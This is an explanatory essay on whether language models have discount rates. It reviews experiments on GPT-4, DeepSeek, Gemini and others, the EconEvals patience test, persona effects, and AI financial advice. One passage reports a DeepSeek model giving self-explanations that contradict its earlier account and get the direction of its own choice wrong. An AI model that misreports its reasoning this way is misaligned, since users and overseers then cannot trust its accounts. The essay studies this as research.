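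Reasoning had a larger effect than grammar, raising the share of choices for the later reward from 16% to 34.5%. GPT-4's written reasons included urgent needs, other investments and risk, and it cited risk more often as the delay grew. Goli and Singh conclude that such reasons can suggest hypotheses to test on people, but that inferring preferences directly from the model's choices could be misleading.

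### Twelve models and a list in cents

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* tests more directly whether the answers change with the character. It covers 12 models, two each from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba. It uses the price list described earlier, in which the sooner payment falls from 20 cents to 13 over eight rows. Each model had to reply with only the number of the first row where it would choose to wait.

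An instruction before the list gave the model a character or a situation. One told it to forget that it was an AI and answer as a human. Others told it to answer as an AI assistant, a man, a woman, a finance minister, or a resident of Iran, the United States or Europe. Another placed it in a national disaster with scarce resources, and two more told it to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

The last two instructions should be the easiest to follow, because they nearly specify the answer. The researchers converted each reply into a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95 on this list, so the largest possible gap between the two instructions was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini came near that gap. Some of the other models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when instructed to be future-oriented.

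DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini also changed their answers for some of the characters. They were more patient as finance ministers, less patient in a disaster, and tended to favour the future as AI assistants. None of the 12 models responded to location. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave identical answers throughout. The answers of GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model were so scattered that the researchers compare them to the output of a random number generator.

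### What the models' own explanations are worth

The researchers also asked the models to explain their choices. A DeepSeek model that had picked row 7, where the sooner payment is 14 cents, wrote that it "would prefer to wait" for the 20 cents. When asked how it knew, it replied that it had no personal preferences and had based its answer "on a model of common human decision-making". By its account, it had estimated a typical human discount rate and chosen a switching point that many people would find reasonable. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemini gave much the same reply, although Gemini had just attributed its choice to a "personal valuation" of a 33% return.

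This is weak evidence of imitation, although it reads like an admission. The DeepSeek model had given a different explanation a moment earlier, and nothing in the conversation shows that it did the calculation it described. The description also contains mistakes, such as putting the increase from 14 to 20 cents at about 30% when it is 43%. When the researchers asked the question again, the model switched at row 5, where the sooner payment is 16 cents, and explained that this suggested a lower tolerance for waiting. It suggests a higher one, because the model chose the later payment for a smaller gain. Since the explanation gets the direction of the choice wrong, it probably doesn't describe how the model made it.

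Developers can also train an assistant to deny having preferences, and it would then deny them whether or not preferences produced its choices. The role-play account gives another reason to doubt the denial. If everything a chatbot writes is in character, the denial is too, since an AI assistant in a story would probably also deny having preferences.

### How human the rates are

If the models imitate people, their discount rates should be similar to people's. Goli and Singh found that GPT-4's were much higher. When they replaced tokens with dollars in the English version, GPT-4's yearly rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in the human studies they cite. In Danish, with kroner, it was 129%, compared with 25% and 28% for people in Denmark.

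However, people's rates also depend heavily on the question. If the hyperbolic function holds for a full year, the drug-free group in Kirby's study would value a dollar due in a year at 17 cents, a yearly rate of about 475%. GPT-4 was patient by that standard, but Kirby's questionnaire offers small amounts and always pays the sooner one today, and people tend to discount more steeply under both conditions. A fair comparison would put the same questions to people and models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues come closer to this by giving newer models the Kirby items, in some cases asking them to answer as a heroin user.

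On the list in cents, the explained answers look more like human answers. The DeepSeek model's switch at row 7 implies a k of about 0.021, a little below the average for Kirby's heroin-dependent participants. Qwen3's switch at 16 cents, described earlier, implies a k close to the average for his drug-free participants. The shape of the discount curve can also look human. GPT-4o's answers, for example, are close to hyperbolic.

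GPT-3.5 is the hardest case for the imitation view because, unlike people, it doesn't respond to being offered more money. It could still be imitating people, only badly, but if the view is compatible with any rate, then a human-like rate is no evidence for it. A better, more limited version of the view is that capable models answer roughly as people would, while weaker ones imitate people poorly.

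### How far the answers follow the persona

If a model imitates human answers, its discount rate should also change when the prompt gives it a different character. For most of the 12 models, the rate did not change even when the prompt explicitly stated the character's time orientation. It did change for the two models that reasoned before answering, but only for some characters. The rates did not change with location, which is evidence against accurate imitation if people in Iran, Europe and the United States differ in patience.

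The response may be weak partly because a prompted character doesn't fully replace the assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) finds that a model's role-play personas keep a core of internal features associated with the assistant, which characters in stories lack. If this applies more widely, the "survey participant" in an experiment like Goli and Singh's is still partly the assistant, and its answers would be a poor guide to those of human respondents.

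When the answers change with the persona, as they did when Llama 3.3 played politicians, they count against a preference of the weights but not against a preference of the persona. The imitation view and the persona view both predict this change. They differ on whether the default persona has stable preferences that help to produce its choices.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested this for choices between tasks. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, and used the choices to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts these utilities from the model's internal activity. When the models answered as the assistant, with no persona instruction, the predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

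The direction that the probe found in the model's activity also affected the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues added this direction to Gemma's activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task's activity they added the direction to.

Gilg and colleagues then gave the model an evil persona. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with this persona's utilities, even though those utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. The personas seem to share some of the machinery for evaluating options but use it to favour different things. The study found no clear sign of a preference that stays the same under every persona.

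That last result fits the claim by Shanahan and colleagues that no single agent with its own wishes stands behind the characters. The rest of the experiment fits less well with their idea that characters are fleeting, because the assistant's preferences appear without any persona instruction and changing their internal representation changes what the model does. A supporter of the imitation view can answer that a good actor must also track what the character likes. But if the model plays the same character by default in nearly every conversation, and that character's likes determine what the model does, there is little practical difference between playing a character with preferences and having them. Shanahan and colleagues concede something similar about agency when they write that once role-play can affect the world through tools such as email, the distinction between acting for oneself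 and pretending to "starts to look a little moot".

A stable default persona could therefore hold a preference, at least on the dispositional account. Whether it holds a time preference depends on whether its answers about delay are as steady as the task choices that Gilg and colleagues studied. Given the same list twice, the DeepSeek model switched at row 7 the first time and row 5 the second, which lowers k from about 0.021 to 0.011. Kirby's heroin-dependent participants and the drug-free group differed by nearly the same ratio. A person whose measured patience changed that much between two sittings would not have a reliable score, although this is only one repetition with one model.

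## The objection that a text-only model has nothing to discount

Suppose the DeepSeek model had switched at the same row both times. A sceptic could still deny that its answers measured patience, because the model was never going to receive 14 cents in one week or 20 cents in four. The objection goes like this:

1. A discount rate compares benefits or costs to one subject at two times.
2. A text-only model receives neither of the payments in the prompt and has nothing to spend them on.
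3. It doesn't wait for them either. The answer follows the prompt just as quickly whether the prompt mentions a week or 30 years.
4. So the model has no benefits at two times for a discount rate to compare.
5. The number computed from its answers therefore has no referent, meaning that there is nothing it is the discount rate of.

Economists do define time preference in roughly this way. Cheung writes of decisions that "involve benefits and costs at different points in time". Strictly speaking, economists want to know how people discount satisfaction. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues explain in *Measuring Time Preferences* (2019) that experimenters turned to money as a substitute because it is hard to hand out units of satisfaction.

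A small change to the hyperbolic function shows how much the missing payment matters. If p is the probability that the chooser actually gets the money, then

V = p × A / (1 + kD)

In a paid experiment, p is close to 1. For a text-only model, p is 0 for both options, so $55 today and $75 in 61 days are each worth nothing to it, whatever k is. A random utility model would predict that it chooses each option with probability 1/2 on every item, and no set of answers could distinguish a patient language model from an impatient one.

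Capable models don't answer as if they had nothing to discount. GPT-4's choices, for example, depended on the interest rate. Either these models mistake the offers for real ones or, more plausibly, they answer as if the offers were real. The dispute is about whose discount rate the answers then describe.

### Preference as an evaluation

Dispositionalists require only a stable tendency to choose. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues for a stricter definition, on which a preference is an all-things-considered comparative evaluation. A person prefers one option to another if they rank it higher after considering everything they think relevant to the options' value. Someone who enjoys wine more than water can still prefer water tonight because they are driving home.

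Choices alone don't reveal such evaluations, because they also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, but this doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her. Similarly, if a model treats a Kirby item as an exercise, it may output "now" as the likely answer without ranking the two payments.

Hausman's account therefore makes it harder for an elicited rate to count as a preference, but it doesn't support the claim that the chooser must benefit. People have preferences about what happens to strangers and what happens after their own death. A woman writing her will may want her grandchildren to inherit at 18 rather than at 30. She is comparing outcomes at two dates, though she will receive nothing and won't live through the delay. A model could likewise rank an earlier end to a famine above a later one without gaining anything from either.

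The objection is too broad if it is meant to cover every preference about timing, but it is much stronger against the usual money questions about what "you" would prefer to receive.

### Why people discount

On Hausman's account, a preference for $55 today already includes every reason for wanting money early. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) traces discounting to three broad origins: impatience itself, the risk of being unable to collect the reward later, and changes in the standard by which people value it, such as inflation. People also have investment opportunities and needs that change over time.

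The risk of non-payment can produce a discount rate without any impatience. If a payer has a constant 2% chance of disappearing each year, a perfectly patient person should discount the promise at about 2% a year. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that if the person doesn't know the size of this risk, their discounting can be hyperbolic. If their beliefs about the daily risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average probability that the payment survives for D days is 1/(1 + kD), which is the hyperbolic discount function. So a hyperbolic curve like GPT-4o's could come from doubts about payment alone.

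A text-only model could account for such a risk only as part of the scenario, because its own chance of getting the money is zero on both dates. The same is true of the risk of death. Developers retire their models, but a model that was never going to be paid loses nothing if it is retired before the payment date. Even in people and animals, mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than researchers observe, according to Tannira and Bettencourt.

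A text-only model has no investment opportunities or changing needs. It can't put $55 in a savings account, and it has no rent due on Friday. These things measurably affect people's choices. Cohen and colleagues describe a study of low-income people by Carvalho, Meier and Wang, in which present bias differed before and after payday in choices about money, but did not differ significantly in choices about work.

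That leaves impatience, and its nearest equivalent in an artificial system may be the discount factor in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results. This factor, usually written γ (gamma), reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the weight of an immediate one. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that engineers mostly choose γ for computational convenience. It also applies to steps of training, which for a language model may be tokens, and there is no fixed way to convert it into a rate for dollars and months.

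Most reasons for discounting can still appear in the prompt or the model's answer. For example, GPT-4's output included urgent needs and other investments. The person in the scenario might have these reasons, and an answer can be sensible for that person without revealing anything about the model's own situation.

### Real and hypothetical rewards

Individual experiments support the finding that people answer hypothetical questions about money much as they answer real ones. In 2002, Matthew Johnson and Warren Bickel gave the same people real and hypothetical choices and found no significant difference. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2020) lists several later studies with the same result, one of which also found no difference in brain activity. However, most of these studies were small, with 6 to 60 participants.

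Brañas-Garza and colleagues therefore ran larger experiments, randomly assigning people to different payment schemes. The published version of *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* covers 2,038 people in Spain, Nigeria and the United Kingdom. It rules out an effect of hypothetical payment larger than 0.18 standard deviations on any of its four measures. If patience followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move the middle person to about the 57th percentile.

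People sometimes discount real and hypothetical rewards differently. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, a review, describes a study in which smokers discounted real cigarettes more steeply than hypothetical ones. For money, though, the evidence is good enough to reject the idea that an answer means nothing unless the respondent actually receives the amount they chose.

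People's hypothetical answers are informative because they resemble the choices people make when the offer is real, but a text-only model never gets a real offer. Studies of people show that unpaid answers can measure an existing time preference, but they can't show that a model has one.

### Described and experienced delays

A defender of the elicited rate could argue that people can judge a delay from a written description, so perhaps a model can too.

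Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, compared ways of presenting delays. They had 63 students in Shanghai choose between four coins immediately and a different number later. In one task, the students learned to recognise offers by sound. A higher pitch meant more coins, and a slower pulse meant a longer wait. In another, the offers were in writing, with delays in seconds. In both, students who chose the later option had to watch a clock before they got their coins. In a third, the delays were in days, and the researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision on the promised date.

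Students who were more impatient in one task tended to be more impatient in the others. The logarithm of k correlated at 0.79 between the sounds and the written delays in seconds, at 0.61 between the written delays in seconds and those in days, and at 0.40 between the sounds and the written delays in days.

But the size of k changed greatly. For the average student, a reward lost half its value in about 33 seconds when the delays were in seconds, and in about 52 days when they were in days. Even after Lukinova and colleagues allowed for the different stakes, the discount rates differed by a factor of around 10,000. A follow-up experiment found that people treated a week much like seven days, so the students weren't just ignoring the units. The rates may differ because watching a clock is more unpleasant than going about one's life for a month.

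So a written question can show who is more patient than whom, at least among people, but it doesn't give a discount rate that applies to every length of delay. In all three tasks, the students faced real delays or a chance of real delayed payment, so the study did not test delays that people only imagine.

Steele, Gwinner and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Experience Matters*, using small chocolate sweets and delays of 5 to 30 seconds. In one experiment, 50 people actually waited, and their choices were nearly the same whether the sweets were real or imaginary. In another, the sweets were always imaginary, and 50 people did the task once with real waits and once with imagined ones. The table shows how strongly their choices depended on the relative length of the delays; higher numbers mean a stronger effect.

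| Task done first | Real wait | Imagined wait |
|---|---|---|
| Real wait | 4.61 | 3.53 |
| Imagined wait | 4.28 | 1.24 |

People who imagined the waits before experiencing them responded much less to the length of the delay than they did when they later had to wait. Those who had already waited were much better at imagining the waits.

This difference hardly shows in k, which Steele and colleagues calculated as sensitivity to delay divided by sensitivity to amount. People without recent experience of the waits were less sensitive to amount as well as to delay, so the ratio barely changed. For imagined waits, k was 0.83 in the group that had not yet waited and 0.78 in the group that had. A language model could therefore produce an ordinary-looking k even if its answers barely responded to delay.

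The participants also answered the Kirby questionnaire. In the first experiment, k from the questionnaire correlated at only 0.14 with k from the task in which they actually waited. With 50 people, that is too weak to distinguish from chance. This fits poorly with the correlations that Lukinova and colleagues found, although comparing sweets in 30 seconds with dollars in two months is a harder test than changing the delay within one kind of task.

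A text-only model is always in the position of someone who has only imagined the wait. Its training text contains many descriptions of waiting, which may make up for some of the missing experience. But even adults with a lifetime of waiting misjudged delays of half a minute, so we can't safely assume that descriptions are enough.

### The arbitrage problem

It isn't clear that money choices reveal time preference even in people. Someone who can borrow and save can spend money before or after it arrives. They should then choose whichever payment is worth more at the market interest rate, which economists call arbitrage.

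Suppose a bank pays and charges 5% a year, and an experimenter offers $1,000 today or a larger sum in a year. If there were no bank, a patient person with a yearly discount rate of 1% would wait for anything above $1,010, while an impatient person with a rate of 50% would hold out for $1,500. With the bank, both should behave differently:

- If the later sum is $1,030, the patient person should take the $1,000 and deposit it, because it will grow to $1,050.
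- If the later sum is $1,100, the impatient person should agree to wait, borrow $1,047 today, and repay the loan out of the $1,100. This gives them $47 more to spend now than the immediate payment would.

Both should switch at $1,050. A researcher would calculate a discount rate of 5% for each and learn only the interest rate the bank charges.

Real banks charge more for loans than they pay on savings. Suppose the borrowing rate is 20%, the savings rate is 5%, and a person must choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum in a year. Interest rates alone determine the better choice only when the later sum is below $1,050 or above $1,200. According to Cohen and colleagues, Coller and Williams proposed in 1999 that if the person switches to the later sum somewhere between those limits, the switch reveals their own discount rate.

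Cubitt and Read (2007), in *Can intertemporal choice experiments elicit time preferences for consumption?*, also find this solution unsatisfactory. Someone who would rather spend an extra $20 next week than an extra $15 today might still choose to receive $15 today over $20 next week, because they can spend some of the $15 now and keep the rest. A researcher who assumed they would spend the whole payment on the day it arrived would overestimate their impatience.

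That assumption is very common. Cohen and colleagues found that nearly 90% of 222 publications on discounting did not allow for people moving their spending between dates. There is good evidence against the assumption. In one experiment, participants chose between an immediate cheque and a larger one in two weeks. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque then waited more than two weeks to cash it.

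People don't seem to be consistent arbitrageurs either. *Individual discount rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) combined the results of many experiments and found an average discount rate of 33% a year after correcting for publication bias. Someone with savings earning 5% should not demand a return of 33%, although someone with high-interest debt might.

In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018) tested directly whether people arbitrage. All 128 students in the experiment used the same bank, and every payment was an instant transfer, so that moving money between dates was easy. The students divided up to $21 between two dates four weeks apart, at interest rates from 0% to 28.5% for the four weeks. An arbitrageur would take everything at the sooner date when the interest rate was below the market's, and everything at the later date when it was above.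 Only a modest fraction of the students did this. On average they left some money for later even at 0%. Their choices also depended on whether the experimenters described the sums as money to receive or money to pay, which should make no difference to an arbitrageur.

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by using work instead of money, since people can't easily borrow or save hours of tedious work. In 2015, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had the same people schedule both work and money. The table gives their estimates as Andreoni and colleagues report them. A β below 1 indicates present bias.

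| Measure | Work | Money |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Yearly discount rate apart from present bias | about 5% | 87% |

Present bias is weaker for money, as one would expect if people were arbitraging. Cheung, Tymula and Wang find the same pattern more generally in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, with an average β of 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. But arbitrage should also bring the discount rate for money close to a market interest rate, and 87% is far above what most people pay to borrow.

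Economists disagree about how serious the problem is. *Can Intertemporal Choice Experiments Elicit Time Preferences for Consumption? Yes*, a reply to Cubitt and Read, reports a direct test and concludes that the preferences that would make money choices misleading are empirically implausible. The experiment by Andreoni and colleagues also suggests that most people answer without considering the market rate. Still, the payday results and the uncashed cheques show that money choices reflect people's finances and habits as well as their patience.

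A text-only model can't arbitrage on its own account, but it can calculate a return. If it switches from $1,000 now to a later payment once that payment reaches $1,050, it may have applied a typical savings rate from its training text, and the elicited rate of 5% would measure financial knowledge. A researcher could check this by stating the savings rate in the prompt. If the switch moved from $1,050 to $1,100 when the stated rate rose from 5% to 10%, the model would be calculating a return. Its answer could be good advice for a user with a bank account, whatever the model's own preferences.

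### What a text-only model could discount

Because of the arbitrage problem, money questions may measure people's time preferences badly too, so their doing so for models is a less serious objection. But people consume things at different times, so there is a fact about how they value later consumption even if a questionnaire gets it wrong, whereas a text-only model has no later consumption to value.

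The objection therefore holds only in a narrower form. A discount rate elicited with money questions can't be the rate at which a text-only model discounts benefits to itself, but it may still describe how the model ranks outcomes at different dates for other people or for a character in the prompt.

Rewards that a model can actually receive, such as the tasks in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, might partly answer the objection. Tasks, like people's hours of work, are hard to trade on a market. Whether a task benefits the model depends on the theory of benefit. A dispositionalist would say it does if the model reliably chose it, while a hedonic theorist would ask whether the model enjoyed it.

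Calendar delays would remain a problem. Suppose a researcher offers a model one task now or two tomorrow, or three more messages now or ten tomorrow. Nothing in the model runs during the intervening day. When the conversation resumes, the input is the same as it would have been after one second, except perhaps for a date. If the researcher starts a new conversation, a different virtual instance may get the reward, so it isn't clear that one subject is making the trade-off.

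To make the model go through the delay, the researcher would have to fill it with processing. For example, a model could choose between writing one poem immediately and writing two after copying out 5,000 tokens of random digits. If it was indifferent, and two poems were worth twice as much to it as one, the hyperbolic formula would give

k = (2/1 − 1)/5,000 = 0.0002 per token

This discount rate would apply to something the model did and a delay it went through, but it might equally measure an aversion to copying digits. Some experimenters have already had models carry out their chosen option or wait in simulated time.

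A discount rate per token would not provide a rate per year. *Large Language Models Live in Time*, a speculative forum post, discusses several units that might count as time for a language model, including tokens, passes through the network and steps in a simulated environment. None of these units corresponds to a fixed amount of calendar time, because a user may reply after a second or a week. A researcher also could not assume that a model that was patient over 5,000 tokens would be patient about dollars and months. The same students in Shanghai did every task, and their discount rates still changed by a factor of 10,000 when the delays went from seconds to days.

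## The elicited rate as a tendency in the model's advice

On the advisory view, the elicited rate describes how a model trades a user's present against the user's future when it chooses for them. If someone asks whether to take $100 now or $106 in a year, and follows the model's advice to wait, they go without the $100 for that year. The rate therefore matters whether or not the model prefers anything, and the objection that a text-only model has nothing to discount, because nothing happens to it between the two payments, doesn't apply to advice.

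### Why the default matters

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys suggesting that over half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have used language models for personal finance guidance. These users can't give instructions for every trade-off in advance, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out, so the model settles the rest by default. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) adds that even an AI agent with no preferences of its own can act against its user's wishes, because people can't fully put their own preferences into words.

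The default can differ greatly from what users would choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) gave 300 people in the United States a choice between 150 tokens in 30 days and a larger number in 60 days, with each token worth a tenth of a cent. On average, people wanted at least 300 tokens to wait the extra month. GPT-4o, instructed to answer for a busy user, chose the later payment once it reached 175 tokens.

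The participants didn't expect this. They could earn a bonus for predicting GPT-4o's answer, and their average prediction was 282 tokens. People who demanded more tokens themselves also expected the AI to demand more. In a later experiment, another 300 people predicted the answers of other humans, and their average prediction was off by only about 6 tokens. In a mathematical model by He and colleagues, people who overestimate how closely an AI matches them delegate too many decisions to it. An improvement in the AI can even leave such people worse off, if it leads them to start delegating before the AI is good enough.

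### The patience test in EconEvals

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) includes a discounting test built around this kind of delegation. The prompt tells the model that it is choosing for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum later. The model must explain its reasoning and then answer A or B. The table shows the sets of later sums and the range of yearly discount rates each set can detect.

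| Delay | Later sums | Step | Yearly rates covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | $0.10 | 1.2% to 58.5% |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | $0.50 | 1.0% to 28.0% |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | $1 | 1.0% to 18.2% |
| 5 years | $111 to $250 | $1 | 2.1% to 18.3% |

Each model answered each question 20 times, and the order of the options was swapped in half of the repetitions. With 240 different sums, this makes 4,800 answers per model.

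The implied rate, which Fish and colleagues call the litmus score, is the yearly interest rate that best fits these answers. They use continuous compounding, so an adviser with a rate r is indifferent between $100 now and

X = 100 × e^(rT)

after T years. At 6%, X is $106.18 after one year and $134.99 after five. A perfectly consistent adviser would never choose the later sum when it was below X and would always choose it when it was above. On a graph of how often the adviser waits, this is a step from 0 to 1 at X.

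Reliability measures how close the model's answers come to such a step:

reliability = 1 − (area between the model's curve and the step) / (width of the range of sums)

Suppose a model never waits a year for $104 or less, and waits for $105 in 25% of trials, for $106 in 50%, for $107 in 75%, and for $108 or more every time. The range from $101 to $120 is 19 dollars wide. If the step is at $106, the gap between the curve and the step consists of two triangles, each with a base of 2 and a height of 0.5, so the total area is 1. Reliability is then 1 − 1/19, or 0.95. Other steps fit less well:

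| Step at | Implied yearly rate | Area of the gap | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $104 | 3.9% | 2 | 0.89 |
| $106 | 5.8% | 1 | 0.95 |
| $110 | 9.5% | 4 | 0.79 |

Fish and colleagues try every rate from 0% to 20% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, average the reliability over the four delays, and keep the rate with the highest average. A model that answered at random would score 0.5, so a reliability of 0.75 is halfway between chance and perfect consistency. A model that always chose to wait would score 1, because its answers would perfectly fit a rate close to zero.

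Competency measures whether the model can apply a discount rate, scored as the share of correct choices. For this test, the prompt adds that the user wants decisions consistent with a specific yearly rate from 1% to 20%. The later sums are the two just below the correct cutoff and the two just above it. At 10% over one year, the cutoff is $110.52, so the model should reject $109 and $110 and accept $111 and $112.

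### Results for 16 models

Developers released these models between 2024 and late 2025 and have since brought out newer ones. The last four columns give the implied rate when Fish and colleagues fitted each delay separately.

| Model | Implied rate | Reliability | Competency | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
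| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 0.98 | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | not tested | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
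| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
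| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% |

Fourteen of the 16 implied rates lie between 3.8% and 7.5%, and newer models tend to be more reliable. The remaining differences can still change the advice. For a one-year wait, GPT-5 mini's cutoff is about $103.50 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's is about $112.70, so they will usually give opposite recommendations when the later sum is $108.

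Nine models have their highest rate at one month. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may include an allowance for the trouble of waiting, and mention hyperbolic discounting as another explanation. A small fixed allowance would be enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an adviser applies a 5% interest rate and also counts any wait as a $1 nuisance. The implied rates are then 16.9% for one month, 6.9% for six months, 5.9% for one year and 5.2% for five years, which looks rather like GPT-4o's rates.

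Gemini 3's 24.8% is the extreme case (it lies above the 20% ceiling, so the search for single delays must have gone higher). In one of 20 trials, this model chose $100 now over $105 in a month, turning down a return of about 80% a year. Its response gave the reasons that the user might need the cash in an emergency, that the payer might default, and that $5 wasn't worth the effort of keeping track of a future payment. The response also described the choice as made "in the absence of knowledge regarding your specific financial cushion". These reasons are about the user, and none requires the model to be impatient.

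Reliability can be low even when a model's answers aren't noisy. Gemini 3's reliability is at least 0.89 at each delay taken separately but 0.84 across all four, because no single discount rate fits them all.

### The effect of the user's name

Fish and colleagues repeated the test on six models, adding a line to the prompt that gave the user's name. They used 36 names from a well-known study of discrimination in hiring, nine each associated with white women, white men, African-American women and African-American men. The paper reports results for a one-year delay, although its description of the design says one month.

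The names had little effect on the implied rates. Differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation and differences between names for 0.3%, which is no more than chance would produce. No model's rates differed significantly between the two racial groups of names. Gemini 3's average rate was 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's, a difference of about 80 cents in the delayed sum needed for it to choose waiting. That difference was significant at the usual 5% level, but with 12 comparisons (six models, by race and by gender), at least one would reach that level by chance nearly half the time.

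This is good evidence that a model's rate doesn't depend on trivial details about the user. It is weaker evidence that the rate is a stable trait of the model, because an adviser can learn almost nothing about someone's finances from a name, and the rest of the wording stayed the same.

### A guess about the user, or textbook finance

A sensible adviser would ask about the user's debts and savings before recommending anything. Suppose the choice is between $100 now and $115 in a year. Someone with savings earning 4% should wait, because $100 in the bank would grow only to $104. Someone who owes $100 on a credit card at 24% should take the money and pay off the debt, which would otherwise grow to $124. With a 5% rate, a model's advice would be to wait in both cases, which would cost the second person $9.

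The tests leave the model little room to ask clarifying questions. The test in *EconEvals* requires an answer of A or B. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, the user asks for an answer in just a few words. In 768 answers, the unmodified model never replied that the choice depends on circumstances. The elicited rate therefore reflects whatever the model assumes when it has to answer without the relevant facts.

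The model might be basing its answers on what it assumes a typical person would choose. A DeepSeek model explained its own answers this way in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. But most of the rates in *EconEvals* are far too low to fit this explanation, since people average about 33% a year in money experiments, according to the meta-analysis by Matousek and colleagues. Rates of 4% to 7% look more like what savings or a cautious investment might earn, which suggests that the models are applying textbook finance.

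Textbook finance doesn't fully explain the rates, though. At 5% a year, 151 tokens in 60 days would be enough to replace 150 in 30 days, but GPT-4o's answer was 175 in the experiment by He and colleagues. This implies a yearly rate of about 187%, compared with 12.7% for GPT-4o's one-month choices in *EconEvals*. The stakes in He and colleagues' experiment were about 15 cents, and GPT-4o had to give a number without reasoning first. A model doesn't apply one rate everywhere, even when it is choosing for a user each time.

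The competency test shows that the models can use another rate when the user asks for one, so the default rate matters mainly when the user gives no instructions. The test can't settle where the default comes from, because the prompt specified the rate the user wanted, not the rate the user's bank paid. Varying the bank's rate would be a better test of the textbook explanation.

### Advice over a lifetime

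Choukhmane and colleagues studied advice that takes account of the user's circumstances. They asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts describing their finances and requesting advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22, with realistic wages, job losses and investment returns. At each age, they updated the figures in the prompt, asked for new advice and used the model to convert it into amounts to spend and save. They got similar results with Gemini 3 Flash.

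Almost everyone over 30 who followed the advice built up sizeable savings, whereas many of the people surveyed, at every age, had little.

Because of the arbitrage problem, a choice between dated payments, as in *EconEvals*, may reveal only the interest rate the model assumes. Advice on how much to spend each year is better evidence of how much weight the model gives to the user's future.

Even so, the large savings may not come from deliberately weighing the present against the future. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the advice relied heavily on simple rules for saving and withdrawing money. People following it would cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings to draw on, and would spend too little of their wealth in retirement. An adviser that applies a rule such as "save a fifth of your income" can look very patient without doing any such weighing.

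The advice also depended on how people asked. When the researchers replaced the participants' prompts with a structured one that gave full financial details and referred to economic theory, the model recommended spreading spending more evenly over people's lives. It recommended lower saving rates in response to prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice. So a tendency in the advice depends partly on the model and partly on how its users write their prompts.

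### What the advisory view gives up

If the elicited rate is a tendency in the model's advice, it can't support any claim about what the model wants. A financial adviser who spends her whole salary by the middle of the month may still tell clients to save for retirement. Her recommendations are evidence of her training and her beliefs about the clients, but only weak evidence of her own patience.

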